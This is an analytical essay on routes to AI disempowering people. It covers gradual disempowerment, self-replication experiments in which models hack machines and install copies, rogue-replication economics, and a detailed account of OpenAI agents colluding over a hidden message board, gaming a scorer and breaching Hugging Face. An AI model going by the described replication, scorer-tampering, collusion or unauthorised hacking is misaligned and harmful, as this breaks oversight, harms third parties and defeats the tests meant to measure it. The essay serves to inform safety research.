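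But the skills of general-purpose models are correlated. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, so a system near the top in one of these fields is more likely to be near the top in others. The second reader compared this to a child growing up, who improves at everything and still becomes a specialist. If that is true of AI, as it may well be, a system trying to take power would face other AI systems that were better than it at particular things. Specialisation helps less if people put a specialist in charge of something vital, because a system that already commands the drones does not need to be good at persuading people to let it into the base.

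### Losing power without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues also focus on AI's control rather than its intelligence, but they are alarmed. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't work without people, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. They think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could work without people.

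Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, that money would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. A company that required people to check every decision would lose customers to faster rivals.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems create and spread most of what people read and watch, and increasingly communicate with one another, an idea could thrive among them no matter how badly it affected humans.

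The state is the clearest example of how the process could work. A hypothetical democracy gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and 20% from taxes on company profits. If half the workforce went on strike for a month against an unpopular law, the government could lose about 40% of that month's revenue, so ministers would have a strong reason to listen.

Companies then replace most of their workers with AI because their competitors are doing it. Wages fall, profits rise, and eventually the government gets 80% of its revenue from profits. The same strike would now cost the government only about 10% of its revenue, and AI would keep the power stations and tax offices running. Schools and universities also matter less to the treasury, which no longer depends on a skilled workforce.

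People can still protest in large numbers. Governments have usually had to worry that soldiers and police, who come from the same population as the protesters, would refuse to act against the protests. But this government has replaced many of its soldiers and police with drones and automated surveillance, at first to keep up with a rival country and catch criminals. It can now predict many protests and break them up without asking a human to do it.

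Elections may continue, but ministers rely on AI to draft laws that few voters understand, and they lose little by ignoring election results. A later government can restrict the vote with few consequences for itself. No AI plans to seize power at any point. The systems do what their operators ask, and the operators have sensible reasons for asking.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy. Under the definitions discussed earlier, even relative disempowerment could count as permanent disempowerment if people had no way to regain their influence, but neither kind is a takeover.

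The best historical evidence for the argument about the state comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states rely less on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. No oil state has had a government that needs its people for almost nothing, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen in that case.

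### What level of AI this needs

Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can compete with people in almost every role, cheaply enough that employers switch to it. Such AI would be much closer to human level than to superintelligence. No single system has to do everything, since one could drive lorries while another drafts laws, and none has to defeat an army or devise a secret plan. But together they would eventually have to do much physical work too, or people would keep the power that comes from being needed for it.

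Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by work from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. Wages rise at first because workers are scarce and valuable for the tasks machines can't yet do. A decade of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people will keep their bargaining power.

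By giving control to AI, people could lose it without any AI trying to take it. Handing over control also lowers the level of ability that a deliberate attempt would need. Dung likewise says that humans may hand over infrastructure themselves. An AI that already ran the ports, the police and the tax system could disempower people by ignoring an order, which takes far less ingenuity than capturing those systems from outside.

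### Would the owners still be in charge?

Somebody would own this AI, and if it still obeyed ministers and shareholders, power would have moved to a small group of humans, not to machines. That could be terrible for everyone else, but some humans would still be deciding humanity's future. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would do too much work, too quickly, for owners to oversee closely, and that owners who tried would lose out to competitors. An owner who can overrule the AI only by going bankrupt has little real control. This reply is convincing for companies in fierce competition, but less so for a monopoly or a powerful state, which could survive being slower.

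People might also notice what was happening and use the law to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that one system can corrupt another, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence governments and public opinion for decades. But governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the example supports both sides. The restrictions took a long time, and the voters and doctors who pressed for them kept their influence throughout.

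Protecting people in one area may weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can afford to live, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". It is a good reason not to rely on a basic income alone, though an asset that people own outright, such as shares the government cannot take back, might leave them with more bargaining power than a monthly allowance.

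*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Yet AI depends on chip factories, investors and stable governments. Mass unemployment might cause riots or a collapse in the spending that pays for new data centres before AI could do without people. The objection is strongest against the version in which people become poor. If growth made them richer while they lost influence, they would have less reason to revolt, and companies would have plenty of money to keep developing AI.

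Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect more and more human work to consist of working with AI and controlling it. However, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most decisions, even from a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. If so, the two camps may expect offices to look much the same, but they would disagree about whether a person employed to supervise AI could still say no to it.

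Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with Kulveit and colleagues on more policy than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They describe a world in which people keep those limits, while Kulveit and colleagues explain why companies and governments would be under pressure to remove them.

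### How much people have handed over

Large companies are quickly increasing their use of AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, found that 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisations were scaling agents beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the figure stayed at 22%.

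Companies are scaling AI agents mostly in office work. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT and 11% in knowledge management, but only 3% in manufacturing. An agent that sorts documents has much less opportunity to coerce a country than one that runs the country's factories, though an agent in IT may have access to every computer the company owns.

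The survey shows little sign yet that people are becoming unnecessary. The share of respondents who said AI had added anything to their company's operating profit stayed at 37%. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but only about half as many now say it did. This year 39% expect a reduction. Tinkoff and colleagues found that running costs limited the use of AI at about a fifth of organisations. So far, these results fit the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe better than the idea that people are rapidly becoming irrelevant, although most respondents plan to spend more on AI.

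The most aggressive adopters are further ahead. According to Soni, Claude led about a quarter of the measured work at Anthropic in August 2026, though not fully autonomously. AI Futures Project cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025. These figures show that AI had become common in government offices and that the military wanted it, but not which decisions AI made.

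AI advice alone can matter if nobody checks it. In April 2025, several news outlets suggested that AI might have produced the formula behind President Trump's tariffs, because four popular models recommended something similar when asked. The government denied it. If the story were true, a chatbot that could only give advice would have affected trade with most of the world, though officials could still have rejected its answer.

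Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. It would also help to know how quickly people could take each job back from AI. A port that lets an AI schedule its ships but has staff practise scheduling by hand every month has given up much less control than one that has dismissed its dispatchers, but both would give the same answer in McKinsey's survey.

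## Whether AI can copy itself and stay running without permission

Even an AI with no important job could try to get its own computers and copy itself onto them. Much of Dung's case about AGI depends on whether it could succeed, because copying would turn one system into a workforce that people could not stop by switching off a single machine.

A developer can run a huge number of copies of its own model, but it can also stop them all at once. Self-replication means that the AI sets up more running copies of itself without human help or permission. An AI that is good at making copies may still lose them all within a day. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades language models separately on making a working copy and on keeping copies running.

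### What a copy needs

A self-replicating AI needs its own weights, a computer that can run them, a way to pay for the computer or avoid paying, and a way to survive attempts to remove it.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, so an AI built on one of these models can download itself. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret. To copy itself, one of those models would have to steal its weights from servers that the company already guards against spies, or train a replacement. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can reproduce and even evolve, but that a large one cannot yet feasibly replicate by teaching a new model.

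The computer needs a graphics processing unit (GPU) with enough memory for the model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most with at least the 80 gigabytes of memory that their test model needed. But the owners paid $25,000 or more for each chip, so they have good reason to check who is using it.

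An AI could rent a GPU that can run a small model for $1 to $2 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). But it would need an income and an account, and banks and cloud companies often check their customers' identities. An AI that breaks into someone else's machine pays nothing, but the owner may notice.

The AI could survive attempts to remove it by hiding its copies or spreading them so widely that nobody can find them all, but the copies become harder to hide the more they do.

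### Tests of separate skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure these abilities separately. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Air and colleagues report that in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. That is a generous standard, since a model with a 7% chance per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

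AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at getting money and computing power in simplified tests, but they struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

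AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to replicate in the real world, where they would have to complete several of these tasks in a row without anyone noticing. If an AI had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time.

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai had already made the much bolder claim that two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, had crossed a "self-replicating red line", a limit that many statements on AI safety say no system should pass. Meta's model had produced a separate running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's in 90%. Air and colleagues report that a smaller Alibaba model later did so in 70% of trials, when the team gave it direct access to the target machine.

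That access is the claim's main weakness. The models did not have to steal their weights, find or pay for a computer, or hide from anyone. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* points out that they did not meet the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. But the critique accepts that the models copied their weights and supporting software and adapted when something went wrong. Even fairly weak models could therefore do the installation, which is one necessary part of self-replication.

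### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues, who work with the safety group Palisade Research, added a break-in, telling a model to hack into another computer and set up a working copy there. The model had to find the one security hole in the target's web application, get the login details, take control of the machine, transfer the weights and start the copy. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered requests. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82.

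| Model | Runs that produced a working copy | What the model copied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | A Qwen model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | A Qwen model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | A Qwen model |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | A Qwen model |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | A Qwen model |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | A Qwen model |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0% | Itself |
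| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | Itself |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | Itself |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | Itself |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not, because they had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is good evidence of its skill at hacking and installing software, but an AI trying to multiply would gain much less from installing a different model, which might not share its goals.

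In a longer test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had spread to the United States, then Finland, then India, without human help and using a different security hole each time. This shows that such a chain is possible, but it may not be typical. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, only about one chain in 27 would get through three machines without a failure.

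A population of AI copies can grow even if most attempts at copying fail, as long as the average copy produces more than one working copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of one in three, that takes more than three attempts per copy. At 6%, the larger Qwen model's success rate on the third machine in another test, it takes at least 17.

The targets were also easy. They had no intrusion detection or other layers of defence, they stored login details where real applications rarely do, and the prompt named the machine to attack. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues did not test whether an AI could find GPU servers that it can reach and break into, which they think would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

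### An AI worm on a simulated company network

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Guan and colleagues built one that uses an open language model to work out how to attack each machine it finds. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, Windows machines and smart devices.

On average, the worm took control of about 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. Only 44% of its individual attempts to exploit a security hole succeeded. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, multiplies the success rates of the separate stages and gets about 37% for a complete attack. The worm copied itself to a larger share of machines than that because its copies kept retrying difficult machines, each with a new line of reasoning.

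Most of these copies did not run the model themselves, though. A smart device cannot run a large language model, so the worm installed only its own program there and sent its queries to a machine with a GPU. Because the team was short of GPUs, the worm never had to install the model in the main runs. In a separate test, it installed the model in 22 of 32 attempts. If defenders found the few machines running the model and the worm could not replace them, the other copies would be of little use to it.

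The researchers also helped the worm by writing special tools for the copying step, because the model made so many errors when it tried to install software. Every machine on the network had at least one security hole, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. So the experiment doesn't show how the worm would do on a well-defended network, where most machines might have no hole it could find.

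### Smaller models on cheaper machines

An AI could reach far more machines if it did not need expensive GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this at Anthropic with devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

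GLM-5.2, a more capable model, could complete the whole process in simplified tests, and so could stronger models. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic had removed some security steps from those tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. They think a population of such models might take days to double.

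None of the models that copied themselves in these tests is close to AGI. Models small enough to run on a television box spread easily but can't do much. A model capable of planning a takeover would probably need large, expensive machines that their owners watch closely. This protection weakens over time, because small models improve and open models catch up with closed ones. AISI cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind. If that were still true when a company built the first AGI, and other companies were still publishing their models' weights, an AGI might be free to download within a year and could then copy itself without having to steal its own weights.

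### How fast a paying population could grow

An AI that rents its computers has to earn more than it spends. In an invented example, a copy earns $3 an hour from online work, costs $2 an hour to run, and needs $1,440 to fund the next copy. It makes a profit of $1 an hour, so it would take 60 days to save enough by itself. If all the copies reinvest their profits continuously, new copies start contributing sooner, and the population doubles in

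ln 2 × K / (e − c)

hours, where K is the cost of funding a new copy, e is what a copy earns per hour and c is what it costs per hour. That gives about 998 hours, or 42 days. At this rate, one copy becomes about 440 in a year and a million in roughly two years and three months.

The growth rate depends on the difference between earnings and cost. If earnings fall to $2.50 an hour, the doubling time rises to 83 days, and at $2.10 it is more than a year. At $2 there is no profit, so growth stops, and below that some copies have to shut down.

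Earnings would probably fall, because the copies would compete for work with one another and with legal AI services. Suppose customers will spend at most $30,000 an hour on what the copies offer. If there are 10,000 copies, each can earn $3 an hour. With 12,000, each earns $2.50, and with 15,000, each earns $2, which is just enough to cover its running costs. The population then stops growing, even if every copy is excellent at its job, unless the copies find a new source of income or cheaper computers.

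### METR's rogue replication model

In 2024 METR described a threat it called "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and multiply outside anyone's control. It found no decisive barrier to the agents growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. The population's size would depend on how much the agents could earn, how much hardware they could get and how well they could avoid the authorities. In one example METR considered, agents captured 5% of the money criminals make from email scams on businesses, which would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

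At $2 an hour per copy, $200 million a year from a share of email fraud would keep about 11,000 copies running. A million copies would cost about $17.5 billion a year. The cost per copy could be much lower, since one GPU can often serve several copies at once. Even so, fraud on this scale seems enough for only thousands of copies, and running millions would probably require a much larger business or free hardware.

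Later evidence changes METR's picture most on the question of free hardware. Guan and colleagues' worm ran on machines it had broken into, so each additional victim cost the attacker nothing. An AI that runs this way doesn't have to earn money. Its growth is limited by how many machines it can break into and how quickly their owners get them back. Air and colleagues also showed that open models can carry out both the break-in and the copying, at least against weak defences.

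The case that AI could copy itself into a very large population is still mostly theoretical. None of these tests required an AI to earn money, get hardware, copy itself and outlast people trying to remove it, all in a single run. Humans also started every test and told the AI what to do, though this matters less for judging what an AI could do if it tried.

AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped it from the capabilities that trigger a certain level of safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. Models' replication scores were rising over the same period, so the change doesn't suggest that they had become worse at it.

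### Whether people could shut down a spreading AI

Shutting down an AI is fairly easy when people know where it is running. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking skills. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents were working from AISI's own systems, which gave staff an advantage that nobody would have against an AI spread across thousands of strangers' computers.

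Ordinary worms are a closer comparison. In 2017 the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted British hospitals. But ordinary worms attack a fixed set of security holes, so people can stop them from spreading by closing those holes. An AI can look for others. Guan and colleagues' worm took control of machines through three holes that became public only after its model's training ended. It read published information about them and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Closing one hole would slow such a worm down, but probably wouldn't stop it.

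Querying a model also makes an AI worm slower. The prototype did so hundreds of times per target and took about five days to reach half of a very small network, which would give defenders more time than they had against WannaCry. Faster chips and better models will shorten that time. Air and colleagues' agents already took only 30 to 60 minutes per copy on their easier targets, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. A population that doubled every hour would pass a million in 20 hours, so it might run out of suitable machines before most victims noticed.

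Moving a large model should be easier to notice than moving an ordinary worm. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and O'Reilly argues that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new victim would be conspicuous. But companies with many GPUs often work with AI, and their staff routinely move files this large. Guan and colleagues also did not try to hide their worm's activity, and they warn that a hostile version could delete records and imitate normal traffic.

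Guan and colleagues recommend that defenders divide networks into small sections, so that a worm in one machine cannot reach all the others, and check every access request, even those from inside the network. They also suggest using AI to find and close security holes before attackers find them. Clark imagines defensive AI agents that patrol the internet like white blood cells. No one has yet tested these defences against a large AI population.

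Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy. In the invented example where the population doubles every 42 days, it grows by about one sixtieth each day, so removing slightly more than one copy in 60 every day would make it shrink. If it doubled every five days, defenders would have to remove about 13% of it each day. They would also have to keep removing copies, because under the original conditions a single survivor could become 440 copies within a year.

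Removing every copy of a rogue AI may be impossible in practice. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008 and had no intelligence, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. Many owners of smart devices never update them, and an infected television box may keep working well enough that nobody checks it. A company also cannot recall weights it has already published, so even if people deleted every rogue copy, somebody could download the model and start another.

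Shutting down an AI is therefore still a good response if it is running only on its developer's servers and someone notices the problem in time. Once copies have spread elsewhere, the best realistic outcome may be to keep their number small.

### A large population is not yet a powerful one

An AI does not seem to need superintelligence to copy itself, since fairly small models can already do so on undefended machines. An AGI would presumably be much better at it. It is less certain whether an AGI could keep a large number of copies running against competent defenders.

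But a million hidden copies would lack most of what a government or army has. They could not openly own land, run factories or command troops, and people would still operate the power stations and make the chips that the copies depend on. The copies would also have little time to change this. In the invented example, two thirds of what a copy earns pays for its own computer, and the rest pays for new copies, so any money spent on bribes or weapons research would slow the population's growth. Copies on stolen machines pay no rent, but the more computing power they use, the more likely the owner is to investigate.

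AIs that copy themselves and keep running without permission could certainly do harm. The NotPetya worm caused more than $10 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to think. If an AI had done that, it would easily have passed Stix and colleagues' threshold for Bounded loss of control. But people repaired the damage and went on governing themselves.

A hidden population of AI copies would gain time. A rogue AI on a single server can be shut down once its owner finds it, whereas a scattered one can lose most of its copies, learn from the failure and try again. Nobody can retrain it in the meantime. It could also use that time to recruit helpers and save money, as the copies in Karnofsky's scenario do. But it would eventually have to use its numbers to gain control over buildings, weapons or governments, which is much harder to hide.

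## Whether many AI systems would act together against humans

A million copies of an AI that each control $100 can buy very little separately, but together they have $100 million. The argument from numbers only works if the copies pool their resources. Otherwise, each copy makes its own weak attempt to disempower humanity. The copies may also compete for the same servers, and people learn about the rest from each failure.

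Karnofsky assumes in Cold Takes that the copies would cooperate, and Dung expects AI systems to coordinate seamlessly because they can communicate very fast. But fast communication doesn't give them a common purpose, just as stock traders communicate very fast but mostly to compete with one another.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong. In miscoordination, the systems share a goal but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals differ and they harm one another or bystanders. In collusion, they cooperate when people don't want them to. A joint takeover would be collusion on a huge scale, and the systems would have to avoid miscoordination and conflict to carry it out. The paper also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including emergent agency, where a group has abilities or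 goals that none of its members has alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and they were not supposed to be able to communicate. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

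The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a program through one specified security hole and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed environment without internet access. But they all installed software from the same internal service, and some discovered that they could use it to leave messages for one another. Most of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the agents' message board were among those 198.

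Agents had done this before. In May, an agent in training that couldn't get a file left a note asking whether anyone else had it, and others began leaving notes too. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the software service. OpenAI replaced it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on.

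Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on a new board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

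Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted their answers. Instead, they set up large projects to fool the scorer, tamper with it or falsify the records they expected it to read. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent.

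On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet, and the next morning it found a weakness in the company's systems. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects, and over 90% of the 533 active on the board at the time joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they took under 13 hours to go from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the others the next day. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

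Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several per agent. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as trying to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

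Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks so that the group could learn more about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One reluctant agent reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational because its own chances were already poor and the result would be valuable to many others.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher for data, but dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be manipulating a stranger. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

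This account has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although the investigators say they flagged any removal that mattered to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that a neutral body should have the same kind of access and editorial independence as American transport accident investigators.

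### From cheating on a test to taking over

The attack is strong evidence that AI agents can organise themselves. Nobody introduced them to one another or gave them a plan, yet within days they had coordinators, specialised teams, shared tools and rules for vetoing risky actions. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it ran.

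It is weaker evidence that nearly all copies of a model would join in, because the 90% that joined were already on a message board that was mostly about cheating. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. Many of the others may never have found the board, or may have had tasks they could solve honestly. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when their tasks were harder and when they were allowed to think more.

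The attack is even weaker evidence about whether AI systems would unite against humanity. These agents were trying to pass a test. They worked hard to deceive an automated scorer but rarely seemed to consider deceiving people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, which is true but very different from wanting to rule anyone. It also reports that agents can be over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they run with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. That is the company's own result, and many agents could still take part. If 6% of a million agents would otherwise do so, a hundredfold reduction would leave 600.

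Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a group of copies that keeps running inside an AI company without its knowledge. The group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch it. As the company gave more of its work to AI, the group might gain control of the company and its next models. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the group could seize power.

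The agents on the message board had already done some of this on a small scale. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, so the project continued after the first agent's run ended. But a takeover would take much longer than a test, and the agents would need a goal that lasted beyond the test. Newer models would have to share that goal or have some other reason to help. Cotra's scenario is most plausible if training gives successive models the same lasting goal, or if the group can influence how the company trains them. No one has found such a goal in the July agents.

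### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model are the AI systems most likely to act together. They have the same weights, so if training has given one of them a goal that conflicts with human interests, the others probably have it too. They also think alike, so they can understand one another more easily. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to contain too little information, perhaps because the writer and reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

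But identical weights don't guarantee identical aims. If a bank uses one copy to defend its network and a thief uses another to break in, the copies have opposite instructions. Even copies with the same instructions can be rivals if each aims for its own task to succeed rather than everyone's, just as two equally ambitious people may compete for one job. In July, one agent proposed an experiment to help the group, then called off its own version minutes before finishing because it estimated a more than 10% risk of failing its own task. Others made the opposite choice, so copies of the same model can evidently differ on this.

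Copies also share mistakes, whereas a thousand human engineers would be less likely to all make the same one. Hundreds of agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and this belief shaped days of their work. When some agents' environments began to crash and restart, others announced a pattern on very little evidence and told teams to prepare for the next wave, which did not come when they predicted.

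The agents also had trouble knowing whom to trust. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents responded by signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, but one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. Conspirators would most need to know whether a sender was working for the humans, and even perfect signatures would only prove who had sent a message.

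Other experiments have found that AI agents work together badly even when they are supposed to cooperate. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven systems in which several language-model agents share a job such as writing software. It identified 14 kinds of failure, including agents withholding information that another agent needed, ignoring what they had been told, and declaring work finished without checking it. Most of those agents ran on models much weaker than the ones in the July attack, so the results are a poor guide to what AGI could do. But they do suggest that working together takes much more than sending messages quickly.

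### Different models from one developer

A company may train two models on much of the same data with similar methods, so a habit that the training rewards can appear in both, even though their weights differ. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents found unofficial ways to communicate when that tool was off, and the training reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

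The July attack involved two of the company's models. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the same message board, used login details that others had posted there and repeated one of their break-ins. They made up only about 5% of the attackers, but far fewer copies of Sol may have been running, so this doesn't show that Sol was less likely to join.

Models can even help one another unintentionally and without communicating. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents from another internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software service. The earlier agents didn't need any information about the later ones. A group of AI systems could build up power this way over several generations of models if nobody removed what each generation left behind.

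One developer can also shut down several of its models at once. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. Cotra's rogue deployment is dangerous largely because it would weaken the company's monitoring from inside, so nobody would know there was anything to shut down.

### Models from rival developers

Models from different companies have the least in common, although they learn from much of the same human writing and their developers use similar methods. OpenAI says that all current frontier language models show reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards.

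However, AI systems that share a fault do not necessarily share a goal. Two dishonest employees may each steal from their employer without helping each other, and either might report the other for a reward. If one model's goal is to maximise its test scores and another's is to use the world's resources for something else, both have a reason to disempower humans, but they would then have to divide those resources between them. Hammond and colleagues describe one obstacle to such deals as a commitment problem, in which neither side can make a promise that the other has reason to believe. If a model helped a more powerful ally overthrow humanity, no court could make that ally hand over the promised share afterwards.

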